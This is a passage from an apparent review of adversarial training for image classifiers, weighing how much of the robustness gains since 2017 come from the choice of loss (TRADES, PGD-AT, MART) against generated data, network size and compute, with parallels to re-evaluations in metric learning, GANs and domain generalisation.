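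Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 wide residual networks with PGD-AT or TRADES, with and without a million generated images, and varied the network's size, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the use of weight averaging. The choice of loss mattered a good deal without generated images, but adding them made it matter less and network size matter more. This makes a large hidden advantage for TRADES less likely, although a million images is far fewer than 300 million.

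The same study ranks the loss among the three most important factors, with generated data and network size, but this doesn't contradict the 4% share because the ranking can't be converted into a share of the rise since 2017. The ranking comes from a statistical model that predicts a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings, and it measures how useful each setting was for prediction among those 320 networks. The model didn't include weight decay or early stopping, so the ranking leaves them out. Weight averaging was used only in the 400-epoch runs, not the 100-epoch runs, so its importance includes the effect of longer training. The ranking does show that the choice of loss makes a detectable difference, as the matched comparisons also showed.

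Even a small share of the gain can be worth the extra computation. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a curve to the best accuracy at each level of computation, with accuracy proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, going from 60% to 61% takes about five times as much computation, while TRADES takes only 8% more than PGD-AT. The factor of five is very rough because the exponent has only one significant digit. Extra computation can also help more than the curve predicts if it is used well. For example, doubling the epochs with 20 million images added two points.

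Bartoldson and colleagues took this further by working out how to divide a fixed budget between network size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and modelled the loss under attack as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The fit suggested that the previous record network was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images for the same total computation, scored 0.90 points higher. So about a third of the last step in the table came without a larger budget, and the other 2.12 points came with one.

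Some pairs of RobustBench entries share an architecture and differ in fewer other ways, so they show the effect of particular changes more directly. Wang and colleagues replaced the images in an earlier pipeline with the same number from a better generator and left almost everything else unchanged. With WRN-28-10, one million images and 800 epochs, accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. Redesigning the WRN-70-16 architecture raised accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%. A 2024 entry with a modified KL loss scored 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for TRADES with the same architecture and number of generated images. That 0.42-point gain is about two and a half times the expected noise between two single runs, so it may well be real, though both figures are probably the best their authors obtained.

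MART does worse in this kind of comparison. Zou and colleagues had reported that it scored about two points higher than RST, which trains with the TRADES loss on extra unlabelled images. On RobustBench, which lists released WRN-28-10 networks from both papers, MART scores 56.29% and RST 59.53%.

The objective could still come to account for a larger share of the gains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to generate images and also trains the classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements across settings and datasets. The alignment changes the objective, but it also brings in information from another trained network, so crediting the gain to the loss alone would be misleading.

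There is also less room for improvement than the scores suggest. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Using GPT-4's answers as well, they judged 727 of these to be invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Three people is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the curve the team fitted, which levels off near 90%.

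### Similar re-evaluations in other fields

As in adversarial training, new objectives in metric learning lost much of their lead when someone retrained the baselines. Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together, and papers had reported large gains from a long series of losses. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared these losses under common conditions in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) and found that the improvements over time were "marginal at best".

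Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images by training against a second network, which is trained to distinguish their output from real pictures. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) found that most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. No tested version consistently beat the original GAN with its usual loss.

In domain generalisation, a model has to work on a kind of data missing from its training set, such as sketches after training on photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested specialised methods on seven collections of datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best of them.

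TRADES has held up somewhat better than most of the methods in those studies, keeping a lead of about a point on CIFAR-10 after equal training and strong attacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings without looking at the test data. This applies to adversarial training too, because the rule for choosing a checkpoint has often improved results more than the choice of loss has.
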